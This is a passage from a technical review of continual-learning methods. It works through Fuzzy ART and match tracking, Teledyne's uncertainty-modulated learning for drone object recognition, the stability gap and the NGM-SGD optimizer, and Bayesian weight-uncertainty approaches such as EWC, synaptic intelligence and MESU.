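Versions of the network that learn from labels attach a label to each category. If a fox activates the category "dog" and matches it well, the network raises vigilance to just above that match, the smallest increase that forces a search for a better category. This procedure is called match tracking.

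### One match in numbers

Fuzzy ART, probably the most widely used version, stores every feature twice, as its value and as 1 minus its value. An input with the features 0.8 and 0.3 becomes (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.7). The numbers in any two-feature input therefore add up to 2. To compare an input with a template, the network takes the smaller number in each position, an operation called fuzzy AND.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | 1 − feature 1 | 1 − feature 2 | Sum |
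|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Template | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Smaller number | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The match is the sum of the smaller numbers divided by the sum of the input, or 1.7/2 = 0.85. A vigilance of 0.8 permits learning and a vigilance of 0.9 forbids it. If the category may learn, its template changes by the rule

new template = (1 − β) × old template + β × smaller numbers

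where β is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With β at 1, which researchers call fast learning, the template becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5) after this one input.

A template records the range of values its category has taken in for each feature. Its first two numbers are the lowest values, and 1 minus each of the last two gives the highest. Before the update, the category covered only 0.7 on the first feature and 0.4 to 0.5 on the second. Afterwards it covers 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.5, a total width of 0.3. In effect, the gate stops categories from growing too wide by limiting this total to the number of features times (1 − vigilance). The limit is 0.4 at a vigilance of 0.8, and 0.2 at 0.9.

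### What shrinking templates protect

The smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them, so the numbers in a template can never rise, and the template shrinks as its ranges widen. This limits forgetting without any further mechanism. With two features, fast learning and a vigilance of 0.8, a template's sum starts at 2 and can't fall below 1.6, so it can change by at most 0.4 however many inputs arrive, whereas plain gradient descent has no such limit.

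The ranges also never shrink, so every input that a category has taken in by fast learning stays inside them and will still pass the test at the same vigilance. Grossberg reports that he and Gail Carpenter published a proof that categories in such a network stay stable whatever sequence of inputs it receives.

Even when the categories are stable, the network's answers can change. Suppose the category in the example has the label "sedan", and two vans arrive with the features (0.75, 0.25) and (0.85, 0.35). Both match the sedan template at 0.825, but the label is wrong, so match tracking sends them to a new "van" category, whose ranges become 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.25 to 0.35. The sedan that the network learned earlier, at (0.8, 0.3), now lies inside both categories.

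The usual activation rule divides the sum of the smaller numbers by the sum of the template plus a small constant, which favours narrow categories. With a constant of 0.1, the van category scores 0.947 and the sedan category 0.944. The network now labels the old sedan a van, although the sedan template hasn't changed since the network learned that sedan. Similarly, if someone gives a familiar input a new label, the network creates a narrow category and uses it for that input instead of the old one, though the old template remains.

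### Outliers and noisy categories

A template that can only shrink can't correct a mistake either. Suppose an unusual sedan, or a bad measurement of an ordinary one, arrives at (0.6, 0.4). Its match with the updated sedan template is exactly 0.8, so at a vigilance of 0.8 the category accepts it. The template's sum falls to 1.6, the lowest value allowed. After this one outlier, the category can never learn from any input outside the ranges it now covers.

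The match measures how unfamiliar an input is, but not why it is unfamiliar. A new kind of vehicle and a blurred photograph of a known one can produce the same mismatch, and both may lead to a new category. Wrong labels also create new categories, through match tracking. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe several variants designed to stop noise or overlapping classes from creating needless categories.

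Gaussian ART, one of these variants, comes closest to separating ignorance from noise. Each category stores an average and a standard deviation for every feature. With one feature, the match is

exp(−½ × (distance from average / standard deviation)²)

An input at a distance of 2 from the average has a match of 0.14 if the category's standard deviation is 1, and 0.88 if it is 4. With a vigilance of 0.5, the category would reject the input in the first case and accept it in the second, as it should according to O'Reilly's argument about noise and change. The average also moves by only 1/n of the distance to the category's nth input, so a single outlier hardly changes a well-established category. But unlike templates that can only shrink, Gaussian ART's averages can move in any direction, and a long run of new inputs can pull them away from old ones.

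### Acetylcholine as a control on vigilance

Grossberg proposes that acetylcholine sets vigilance in the brain. In his account, a mismatch activates part of the thalamus, a relay station, which in turn activates the nucleus basalis, a major source of the cortex's acetylcholine. The acetylcholine reaches neurons in layer 5 of the cortex and weakens the currents that make them less excitable after they fire. These neurons can then trigger a search even when the match would have been good enough before. Short bursts of acetylcholine would raise vigilance after a surprise, and slower changes in acetylcholine would set the usual level of vigilance.

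More acetylcholine therefore makes the system less tolerant of mismatches, the reverse of its effect in Yu and Dayan's model.

The best evidence he cites concerns categories that are easy to confuse. Damage to the nucleus basalis has little effect on how fast rats learn, except when the categories share features. In people, blocking acetylcholine with scopolamine impairs learning of overlapping word pairs more than separate ones. Both results fit the idea that acetylcholine produces narrower categories. They fit Hasselmo's theory about equally well, because weaker recall of old memories would also reduce confusion between similar items. *Resonant Cholinergic Dynamics in Cognitive and Motor Decision-Making* presents the proposal as testable predictions and acknowledges that the supporting data don't generally come from work on vigilance.

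### Teledyne's five tests

*Uncertainty-based Modulation for Lifelong Learning* (Brna, Brown and colleagues at Teledyne Scientific, 2019) extends this kind of network into an algorithm called uncertainty-modulated learning, inspired by acetylcholine and noradrenaline. A separate image network finds objects in each video frame and describes each by a list of features. The algorithm then applies up to five tests.

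| Test | What it checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the image network has found a real object | The algorithm skips the object |
| Category fit | Whether the object matches the most active category | The algorithm tries the next category |
| Similarity | Whether the object overlaps enough with a stored category after all have failed the fit test | The algorithm creates a new category with a new label |
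| Relevance | Whether the object keeps appearing | The algorithm drops it from consideration and learning |
| Persistence | Whether enough recent frames agree on the category | The algorithm withholds its answer |

If the fit is good but the category conflicts with a supplied label, match tracking makes the fit test stricter and the search continues. If a new category passes the persistence test, the algorithm can prompt a person to name it.

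The similarity test partly undoes the protection that vigilance gives. In the published procedure, a category that has just failed the fit test still learns from the object if the two overlap enough. Suppose the fit test requires 0.9, the similarity test requires 0.8, and both use the match from the worked example. The input with a match of 0.85 would fail the fit test but still change the template. The looser threshold would then limit how wide a category can grow.

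Persistence is the most promising of the five for telling change from noise, because a real new object appears over many frames and a glitch rarely does. But Brna and colleagues switched off the list of recent frames in the experiments that produced their accuracy figures, so those results don't test persistence.

### The simulated drone

Brna and colleagues built a small city in a flight simulator and collected images from a car and a drone. They first trained the system on 2,090 ground images: 677 of sedans, 1,097 of vans and 316 of other street objects, such as stop signs and benches. They then trained it on aerial images of sedans and a few other objects, then on aerial images of vans. They supplied labels in all three stages and never showed the ground images again after the first. Finally, they showed it 29 unlabeled aerial images of fire trucks.

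| After training on | Ground views | Aerial sedans | Aerial vans | Aerial fire trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground views | 96.3% | 26.6% | 9.1% | – |
| Aerial sedans | 96.7% | 93.0% | 9.1% | – |
| Aerial vans | 96.7% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 0% |
| Fire trucks, with labels added afterwards | 96.7% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 42.0% |

The system learned the aerial views, and its scores on earlier material hardly changed. The loss of 0.7 points on aerial sedans is one or two test images. According to the project's final report, *Adaptive Learning Through Active Neuromodulation (ALAN)* (Aguilar-Simon, Brna and colleagues, 2022), the network had to choose one of three classes. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so the templates from the ground were misleading from the air. The report gives different accuracies for the ground, sedan and van tests at the end of this sequence (99.9%, 88.9% and 97.5%),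 but there too, learning about fire trucks did not lower any of them.

The fire trucks are the only class in this sequence that the system had to discover for itself, and it had help. The experimenters lowered its tolerance for uncertainty before showing it the trucks and restored the old setting afterwards. The system created several new categories, and a person gave the label "fire truck" to those with at least three images, which covered 13 of the 29. The starting score had to be 0%, because no category had that label yet. Brna and colleagues think many of the trucks it missed fell into new categories that nobody had named, which is plausible, but they did not check.

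In a further demonstration, a simulated drone supplied its own labels. It descended to about 2 metres, where it could already recognize vehicles, and then climbed in steps to 30 metres, learning how each vehicle looked from higher up. After learning about vans at a second intersection, it returned to the first and correctly identified every vehicle from 20 metres. However, the drone relied on the simulator to track which vehicle was which. A real drone would need its own tracker, and the tracker's mistakes would produce wrong labels.

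### How much the gate adds

The ground accuracy in these experiments comes from the same images the system had trained on. This is a fair test of whether later training overwrote the system's answers for those images, and it shows that the system kept them. It doesn't show how well the system recognized new sedans and vans from the ground, before or after the aerial training.

Brna and colleagues extracted visual features with YOLOv3, an object detector that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs, and they also froze all its weights. In an ordinary deep network, later training can alter the features that every older category depends on. Freezing the weights prevents that kind of forgetting. The experiment therefore tests a growing memory of templates on top of fixed features, not a gate that protects a whole deep network.

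The paper's only baseline is YOLOv3 by itself, which identified 79.5% of objects from the ground and 22.3% from the air. YOLOv3 received no aerial training, so its lower score from the air shows that the aerial task was hard but doesn't show that other learners would have forgotten. The paper reports no other method trained on the same sequence of images, and no version of the system without its uncertainty tests.

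Comparing the gated system with two simpler ones would show what the gate contributes. The first would store every training image as its own template, which is roughly what happens at a vigilance of 1. No template would change, so this system should forget no more than the gated one. In the worked example, a separate template for the sedan at (0.8, 0.3) would have kept its label after the vans arrived. Compared with this system, the gate's main benefit is saving memory. The paper's results tables give no template counts, so how much it saves is unknown.

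The other system would keep only one template per class, with no limit on its width. The sedan template would then have to cover ground views, aerial views and everything between them, including some vans. Compared with this system, the gate might well reduce forgetting. A comparison with both systems would show whether the threshold matters beyond keeping the templates separate.

Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that the network learned only from images that fitted badly or that it had misclassified. With fast learning, this restriction barely changes the templates, because an image already within the right category's ranges would not alter them.

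The strength of separate templates is that the network compares every new input with all its categories on the same scale, whichever task they came from. The class-incremental setting requires this, and in van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, protecting important weights failed in that setting. The 42% on fire trucks is a modest first result in the same setting, from very few images.

### Later results from the same project

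The final report on four years of work for DARPA, the American defence research agency, includes harder tests. A drone learned several recognition tasks in sequence, and the evaluators measured "performance maintenance", the average change in a task's score from one evaluation to the next. A negative number means the drone tended to lose skills.

| System | Based on | Performance maintenance |
|---|---|---|
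| Month 9 | Accuracy | −17.5 |
| Month 12, corrected | Accuracy | +2.0 |
| Month 12, one scenario scored again | Precision | −32.2 |
| Month 15, on one of the final scenarios | Precision | −1.9 |
| Month 18, on the same final scenario | Precision | +0.6 |

The month 9 result shows substantial forgetting in a system built around uncertainty-modulated learning, about two years after the first experiments suggested that the problem was solved.

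The scores for month 12 depend even more on the measure. Accuracy gave partial credit for the answer "unknown", while precision counted only the objects that the drone identified with confidence. The system that had seemed to improve with further learning did much worse on precision.

By month 18 the losses had almost disappeared, and on a second scenario the score was −0.2. But precision can hide some forgetting, because a vehicle the drone used to recognize drops out of the calculation if the drone now answers "unknown". Between months 9 and 18, the team also replaced the object detector, rewrote the learning rules and added signals about the current task. In the later tests, the team often inserted offline phases that could reuse samples from earlier training, which is a form of replay. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

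The report compares the system with copies of itself that each learned a single task. This comparison shows whether learning one task helps with another, but not whether the gate prevents forgetting. The team also tested the system without a module that reorganizes stored memories, and retention was better without it. The report doesn't describe a similar test of the uncertainty gate.

One smaller experiment in the report comes closer to a baseline without a gate. The team trained an ordinary network to 98% accuracy on clean handwritten digits, but it scored only 74.1% on noisy, low-contrast ones. They then trained it on the noisy digits at a much lower learning rate. The team assumed that the network had detected the change, so no measure of uncertainty controlled the updates. Accuracy on noisy digits rose to 92.4%, though the team had trained on the noisy test images. Accuracy on clean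 digits fell only to 96.5%, without templates or replay.

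## Raising neuronal gain when predictions are uncertain

A network that trains on old and new data together usually ends up performing well on both, but its performance on the old data can drop sharply just after the new data arrive. This temporary drop is called the stability gap. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, to reduce the gap. Their method, NGM-SGD (noradrenergic gain-modulated stochastic gradient descent), makes larger updates when the network's predictions are uncertain. One would expect larger updates to deepen the drop, and a closely related rule did so in one of the paper's experiments.

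### How the drop arises

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars found the gap in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) by testing networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. On a benchmark with twenty image tasks, a network trained with replay finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged 0.5%. The gap also grew as tasks became less alike. When the rotation between successive sets of handwritten digits increased from 10 to 80 degrees, final accuracy fell by 6.6 points, while the average lowest accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

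They explain that when the new task begins, the network has just finished learning the old tasks, so the loss on those tasks is almost flat and only the new task moves the weights. The old examples counteract this change only after the weights have moved and the old loss has risen. The network therefore partly relearns the old tasks instead of keeping them.

The earlier two-weight network behaves in the same way. Suppose it has learned task A (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and then trains on A and B together instead of on B alone. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs change as follows:

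| Updates | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 8 | 0.42 | −0.47 |
| 40 | 0.81 | −0.88 |
| Long run | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A lower learning rate hardly helps. At 0.01, the output on A still falls to 0.45, though it takes about 85 updates to get there. Changing only w₂, from 0 to −2, would reach the same solution without this drop.

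Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, makes the drop worse because the weights keep moving in B's direction after B's error has shrunk. The output on A falls to about 0.12 with a momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, which together give the same long-run step as a learning rate of 0.1 without momentum.

Large networks seem to have the same problem. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found that performance on old tasks dropped even when the network trained on all the old data. They cite earlier work suggesting that a path without forgetting usually exists, but gradient descent doesn't follow it. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same drop in agents that balanced a pole and kept practising every earlier task. For two of their four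 algorithms, performance stayed high along a straight line between the weights before and after learning a new task, but fell sharply along the route training took.

More old data can't remove this kind of drop, so researchers have tried changing the path training takes. Hess and colleagues removed the part of each update that would raise the old loss. Combined with replay, this raised the average lowest accuracy on rotated digits from 83.1% to 84.1%, but on colour photographs it lowered the figure from 33.2% to 7.2%. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, had more success by starting with the old loss and steadily shifting weight to the new one, which reduced the collapse after task switches. Their method requires some old data and a signal that the task has changed. NGM-SGD doesn't need that signal because it relies on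 the network's own uncertainty.

### From entropy to a larger step

In the paper's one-weight demonstration, large errors raise the gain. The full optimizer uses predictive entropy instead, averaged over each batch of examples:

gain ← γ × gain + (1 − γ) × baseline + η × entropy

The baseline is 1. The decay γ, usually 0.9, makes the gain's excess over the baseline halve about every seven updates once entropy is zero. The entropy scale η ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the benchmark. If entropy stays constant, the gain settles at

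baseline + η × entropy / (1 − γ)

When a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers, the entropy is 0.693, using natural logarithms. With η at 0.1, the gain settles near 1.69.

The gain multiplies the stored weights whenever the network makes a prediction, so that effective weight = gain × stored weight. This affects learning twice. The slope for a stored weight is the gain times the slope for the effective weight, and the gain then multiplies the resulting change again:

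change in effective weight = −learning rate × gain² × slope

At a gain of 1.69, the effective step is about 2.9 times its normal size.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effective weight as the sum of a slow part (the stored weight at baseline gain) and a fast part that fades as the gain decays. They compare this with older networks in which each connection has two weights that learn at different speeds. But at any moment, the fast part is the same multiple of the slow part for every connection the gain acts on, so it can't hold any information of its own.

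In the experiments with digits, the gain also can't directly change the network's answers. Those networks have three layers of weights, no constant terms, and units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and block negative ones. The same gain applies at every layer, so it multiplies every output score by the gain cubed. Raising it makes predictions more confident but leaves the highest-scoring class the same, so any effect on accuracy must come from the weight updates.

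The biological analogy is to the theory that noradrenaline raises neuronal gain, but that theory has little bearing on whether old skills survive. It is also unclear whether people have a stability gap to reduce. Rijksuniversiteit Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (2026) reports that researchers in Groningen and Leuven have begun studying that question.

### What flattening the loss means

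Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues argue that a higher gain makes larger steps safer because it flattens the loss. A flatter loss has lower curvature, meaning its slope changes less as a weight moves. Suppose the loss is 5W², where W is a single effective weight, so its curvature is 10. At a gain of 2, W equals 2w, where w is the stored weight. The same loss is then 20w², with a curvature of 40. The curvature is four times lower when measured in W than in w, and the researchers call this difference flattening. But raising the gain does not change the loss as a function of W. In the 2026 revision, they acknowledge that the effect depends on the choice of coordinates and rename it "effective-coordinate flattening".

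The choice of coordinates does not affect whether a step overshoots. According to *Information Geometric Self-Organization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), gradient descent becomes unstable when step size times curvature exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.05, this product is 0.05 × 40 = 2 in the stored weight. In the effective weight, the step size is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the curvature is 10, which again gives 2. At a gain of 1 the product was only 0.5, so doubling the gain has raised it to the limit. Real networks may be near the limit even before the gain is raised, since *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit.

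The paper also measured curvature during training. After the first task switch on Split MNIST, the curvature of the old task's loss rose much less under NGM-SGD than under momentum SGD or Adam, an optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight. This measurement is more convincing than the change of coordinates, but it doesn't show that the gain's effect on the forward pass was responsible. Curvature could also rise less because the network strays less from its old solution, or because the gain raises its confidence. For example, if the network gives a correct answer a probability of 88% at baseline, a gain of 1.5 in all three layers raises this to 99.9%, which lowers the loss and its curvature without correcting any mistakes.

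### Results with all the old data available

The main experiments used joint training, in which every old example remains available. The table gives the average stability gap, meaning the largest relative fall in accuracy on the first task after each switch. A fall from 98% to 49% counts as 0.5. Plain SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, without momentum or gain.

| Benchmark | NGM-SGD | Momentum SGD | Adam | Plain SGD |
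|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 0.017 | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.034 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.134 | 0.425 | 0.310 | 0.241 |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 0.300 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.332 |
| Rotated MNIST | 0.054 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 0.224 | 0.232 | 0.256 | 0.243 |

On Split MNIST, most of the difference came from the first switch, when the number of digits doubled from two to four. Momentum SGD briefly lost almost all its accuracy on the first two digits and Adam lost 88%, compared with 10% for plain SGD and 3% for NGM-SGD. By the end of training, all four optimizers were about 99% accurate on those digits.

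NGM-SGD clearly beats the optimizers with momentum on most of these benchmarks. Its advantage over plain SGD is much less certain. Plain SGD did as well on Rotated MNIST, and on three others the difference was smaller than the typical variation across plain SGD's five runs. NGM-SGD had a substantial lead only on Split CIFAR-10.

Even that lead may be partly due to tuning. On Split CIFAR-10, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues chose every optimizer's learning rate by final accuracy, but chose the gain settings by both accuracy and stability gap. The reported gap of 0.134 was the smallest among 15 combinations of decay and entropy scale. The largest, 0.325, was worse than plain SGD's.

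For colour images, they applied the gain only to the output layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and trained the rest with momentum SGD. The output layer is a sensible target because replacing it can shrink the stability gap. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) kept a network's features but replaced its trained output layer with a rule that chose the class whose average features were nearest. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the gap fell from 54% to 14% when they computed the averages from all the training data, and to 24% when they used only stored examples for the old classes.

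But this design makes the comparison with momentum SGD harder to interpret, because NGM-SGD both adds a multiplier to the output layer and removes its momentum. The paper reports no version that removes the output layer's momentum without adding the gain. A related experiment suggests that momentum has a large effect. When the experimenters cleared the accumulated momentum at each switch on Split CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 0.425 to 0.230 for momentum SGD and from 0.310 to 0.193 for Adam. On Split mini-ImageNet, however, clearing it increased Adam's gap from 0.384 to 0.561.

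### Applying entropy to the learning rate instead

The paper's most informative experiment takes the gain out of the forward pass. This version, tested on Split MNIST, computes the same signal from entropy but uses it only to set the learning rate:

learning rate = base rate × signal²

At any value of the signal, this produces the same step in the effective weights as NGM-SGD. The network learned new digits well but had the largest average stability gap of the four versions tested. NGM-SGD had a small gap and the highest final accuracy across all the digits.

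This is strong evidence against the simplest uncertainty gate, which speeds up all learning whenever predictions become uncertain. When the task switches, entropy rises while the old examples have almost no influence on the gradient, so the larger steps are determined almost entirely by the new task.

Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the gain works because it also changes the forward pass. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish how. While the gain is constant, the two methods are mathematically identical, since both move the effective weights by the learning rate times the gain squared times the slope. They differ only when the gain changes, which rescales the network's outputs. A rising gain makes predictions more confident, which lowers entropy and limits any further rise. The version that changes only the learning rate has no such limit, so its signal may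 have risen higher or stayed high for longer. The resulting larger steps could explain its larger gap without any flattening. An experimenter could test this by recording the gain during a run of NGM-SGD and using those values to set the learning rate in a second run.

The two remaining versions had small gaps but learned new digits more slowly. In one, the gain depended only on the latest batch. In the other, the gain stayed at its baseline of 1, which makes the method identical to plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. The plain SGD in the main comparison used 0.1, and the experiments included no rate in between. An intermediate rate might achieve much of NGM-SGD's compromise between gap size and learning speed without measuring uncertainty.

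### When most of the old data are gone

Joint training isolates temporary drops, so it can't show whether a method prevents lasting forgetting. An appendix tests this more directly by using replay with a limited number of stored examples. The table compares NGM-SGD with the best result from momentum SGD, Adam or plain SGD, excluding the versions that cleared momentum at each switch. Accuracy on the first task is measured at the end of each task, then averaged.

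| Benchmark | Stored examples | NGM-SGD gap | Best rival gap | NGM-SGD accuracy | Best rival accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.431 | 62.8% | 69.8% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 3,000 | 0.248 | 0.394 | 76.7% | 79.1% |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.503 | 0.485 | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Split mini-ImageNet | 5,000 | 0.541 | 0.490 | 41.0% | 39.9% |
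| Rotated MNIST | 2,000 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 51.2% | 53.1% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 0.316 | 0.296 | 59.9% | 60.3% |

NGM-SGD had the smallest gap in four of the eight comparisons, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean less lasting forgetting. On Split CIFAR-10 with 1,000 stored images, it had both the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy of the four optimizers. Its accuracy on the first task was about 28 points lower than with joint training, while Adam's was about 21 points lower. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues warn that with so few stored images, lasting forgetting also affects the measured gap.

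### What noisy data would do to the gain

When labels are unreliable, predictive entropy stays high, so the gain would never return to its baseline, even in a perfectly trained network. Higher gain tends to make predictions more confident, but training would adjust the stored weights until the predictions matched the noise again. The table gives the long-run step size, as a multiple of the normal one, for a network that predicts as well as the noise allows. The decay is 0.9, and the two entropy scales are those used for Split mini-ImageNet and Split MNIST.

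| What remains uncertain | Entropy | Step at scale 0.1 | Step at scale 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally likely answers | 0.69 | 2.9 | 14 |
| One label in five wrong, spread over nine classes | 0.94 | 3.8 | 23 |
| Ten equally likely answers | 2.30 | 10.9 | 104 |

The steps grow with the noise and stay large while it lasts, whereas a Kalman filter takes smaller steps when observations are noisier. None of the five benchmarks adds noise to the labels to test this.

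Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues partly compensate by hand, choosing a smaller entropy scale for benchmarks with higher entropy to keep training stable, which requires knowing something about the data in advance. They also found that when the number of classes grew, the gain settled higher after each new task, and they suggest that it tracks the accumulated complexity of the tasks. Unreliable labels would raise the gain in the same way.

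One possible remedy is to raise the gain only when entropy exceeds its recent average. Under constant noise, the gain would then return to baseline but could still rise at a task switch. However, a short run of blurred images would also raise entropy, so the network would take its largest learning steps on the least informative images.

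## Weight uncertainty as a separate learning rate for every connection

The gain in NGM-SGD is the same for every connection it acts on, so it can't limit changes to the connections that an old task needs while letting others change. A Bayesian neural network can, because it stores a mean and a variance for each connection. The mean is the best estimate of the connection's weight, and the variance measures how far the right value may lie from that estimate. This variance is the weight uncertainty, and several methods use it to give every connection its own learning rate.

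### Why a well-determined weight should move less

Suppose that, after training on old data, the network's belief about one weight is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². A value at a distance d from the mean fits the old data less well. The penalty for it, as a logarithm of probability, is d²/(2σ²). New data favour some movement, and a small step changes the new loss by about slope × d. The best step minimizes the sum:

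slope × d + d² / (2σ²)

The derivative of this expression with respect to d is slope + d/σ², which is zero when

d = −σ² × slope

This is gradient descent with the variance in place of the learning rate. If two weights have variances of 0.04 and 0.0004, and the slope is 2 for both, the first weight moves by −0.08 and the second by −0.0008, a hundred times less.

The two-weight network from the first section shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose both weights start with a variance of 0.04 and the noise variance is 1. Every example of task A has the input (1, 0), so it carries information only about w₁. Each example adds 1 to the precision (1 divided by the variance) of w₁. After 2,475 examples, the precision has risen from 25 to 2,500 and the variance has fallen to 0.0004, while the variance of w₂ is still 0.04. The data from task A thus produce the ratio of 100 that the first section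 assumed, which let the network learn task B with little harm to A.

Weight uncertainty is epistemic, and it shrinks even when the data are noisy. Suppose a single weight sets the network's predicted probability of heads for a fair coin. Each toss adds 0.25 to the weight's precision (the inverse of its variance), so 1,000 tosses reduce the variance from 0.04 to 0.0036. The learning rate falls with the variance, unlike in NGM-SGD.

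As with other gates that measure only epistemic uncertainty, the learning rates stay low when someone reverses a familiar rule. In continual learning, designers often want this because the old rule may return, but the network can learn the new rule only if other weights can still change.

### Curvature, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence

The precision of a weight is closely related to the curvature of the loss. If the loss on old data rises steeply on both sides of a weight's best value, only a narrow range of values fits those data, so the variance is small. For a bowl-shaped loss the relation is exact:

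variance = 1 / (curvature + prior precision)

The prior precision describes the belief before any data arrived. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) gives the same formula for whole sets of weights, as part of the Laplace approximation, a standard technique that fits a bell curve around a trained model. In the two-weight example, the curvature of A's total loss is 2,475 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, and the prior precision is 25.

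Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, which the first section compared to a spring. It estimates the curvature for each weight with the Fisher information, the average squared slope of the log-probability that the network assigns to an answer. It then adds a penalty for each weight to the new loss:

½ × strength × Fisher information × (weight − old value)²

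The EWC penalty has the same form as d²/(2σ²), with the Fisher information in place of the precision. However, EWC's pull grows as the weight moves away from its old value, whereas a low but fixed learning rate only delays the change. A Bayesian learner avoids this problem because its variance keeps shrinking, so the weight settles at a compromise between the old and new evidence.

Synaptic intelligence (SI; Zenke and colleagues, 2017) estimates each weight's importance during training. It divides the weight's share of the fall in the loss by the square of the distance the weight has moved. If the loss is quadratic and training reaches the minimum, the fall is half the curvature times the distance squared, so the ratio equals half the curvature. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as approximating curvature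 one weight at a time. In their usual forms, both also require the boundaries between tasks to be marked.

### An early version with soft and hard gates

*Uncertainty-Guided Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ebrahimi, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2019) uses weight uncertainty as an explicit gate. The soft version multiplies the learning rate of each weight's mean by the weight's standard deviation instead of its variance. Two weights with variances of 0.04 and 0.0004 have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.02, so their learning rates differ by a factor of 10, rather than the factor of 100 given by the derivation above. The choice was empirical. On a small test with two groups of digits, this rule had the highest accuracy of the variants compared, at 99.2%, although the others all reached at least 98.0%.

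The hard version ranks the weights in each layer by the size of each weight's mean divided by its standard deviation. It freezes the highest-ranked weights and sets the others to zero, which frees them for later tasks. After task A in the two-weight network, w₁ scores 1/0.02 = 50 and w₂ scores 0, so the method would freeze w₁ and free w₂ for task B. It also saves a mask, a record of which weights belong to each task, so that it can switch w₂ off when task A returns. Choosing the right mask requires knowing which task is current.

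The table gives the average accuracy after the last task. The numbers in brackets are the average change in a task's accuracy, in points, after the network learned it.

| Benchmark | Soft gate | Hard gate | Bayesian network, no gate | EWC | All tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, 5 tasks | 99.6% (0.0) | 99.3% (−0.7) | 93.4% (−6.5) | 95.8% (−4.2) | 99.9% |
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 97.4% (0.0) | 97.2% (−1.0) | 90.0% (−0.6) | – | 98.1% |
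| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 79.4% (−0.7) | 77.3% (−1.9) | 68.9% (−7.4) | 72.5% (−1.5) | 83.9% |
| Eight image collections | 84.0% (−0.8) | 80.4% (−2.5) | 43.1% (−23.1) | 50.7% (−18.0) | 84.1% |

On the eight collections, the soft gate nearly matched training on all of them at once and beat the strongest competing method, which learns a mask for each task, by about two and a half points. The hard version loses performance only when it sets weights to zero at the end of each task, because the frozen weights can't change afterwards.

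The comparison with the ungated Bayesian network, which should isolate the effect of the gate, is less clear than it looks. On Permuted MNIST, the ungated network lost only 0.6 points after learning each task but finished more than seven points behind, so nearly all of the gap must come from learning the tasks less well initially. On the eight collections, it learned the average task to about 66%, compared with 85% for the gated network. A gate that slows learning shouldn't improve performance on new tasks that much, so the baseline may have had poor settings. Even so, settings alone can't easily explain why it then lost 23.1 points on those collections, while the gated network lost 0.8.

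These experiments gave each task its own output layer. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried shared outputs with no information about the task, and the soft version still scored 71.2% on the CIFAR tasks and 76.8% on the eight collections. In the same test, however, the ungated network scored 98.1% on split digits, where unprotected networks normally retain only the last group. Until someone explains that score, the results with shared outputs are weak evidence for the gate.

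### Learning with a window on the past

Bonnet and colleagues call their method MESU, for metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty. Metaplasticity means a change in how readily a connection changes. Their starting point is that ordinary Bayesian learning keeps all its evidence for ever, which causes trouble in a network of limited size. MESU aims instead for a truncated posterior, the belief that the network would hold if it had seen only the last N batches of data. In principle, each new batch requires one multiplication and one division:

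new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the newest batch / probability of the oldest batch

Both probabilities depend on the weights. The multiplication is ordinary Bayesian learning, and the division removes what the oldest batch contributed.

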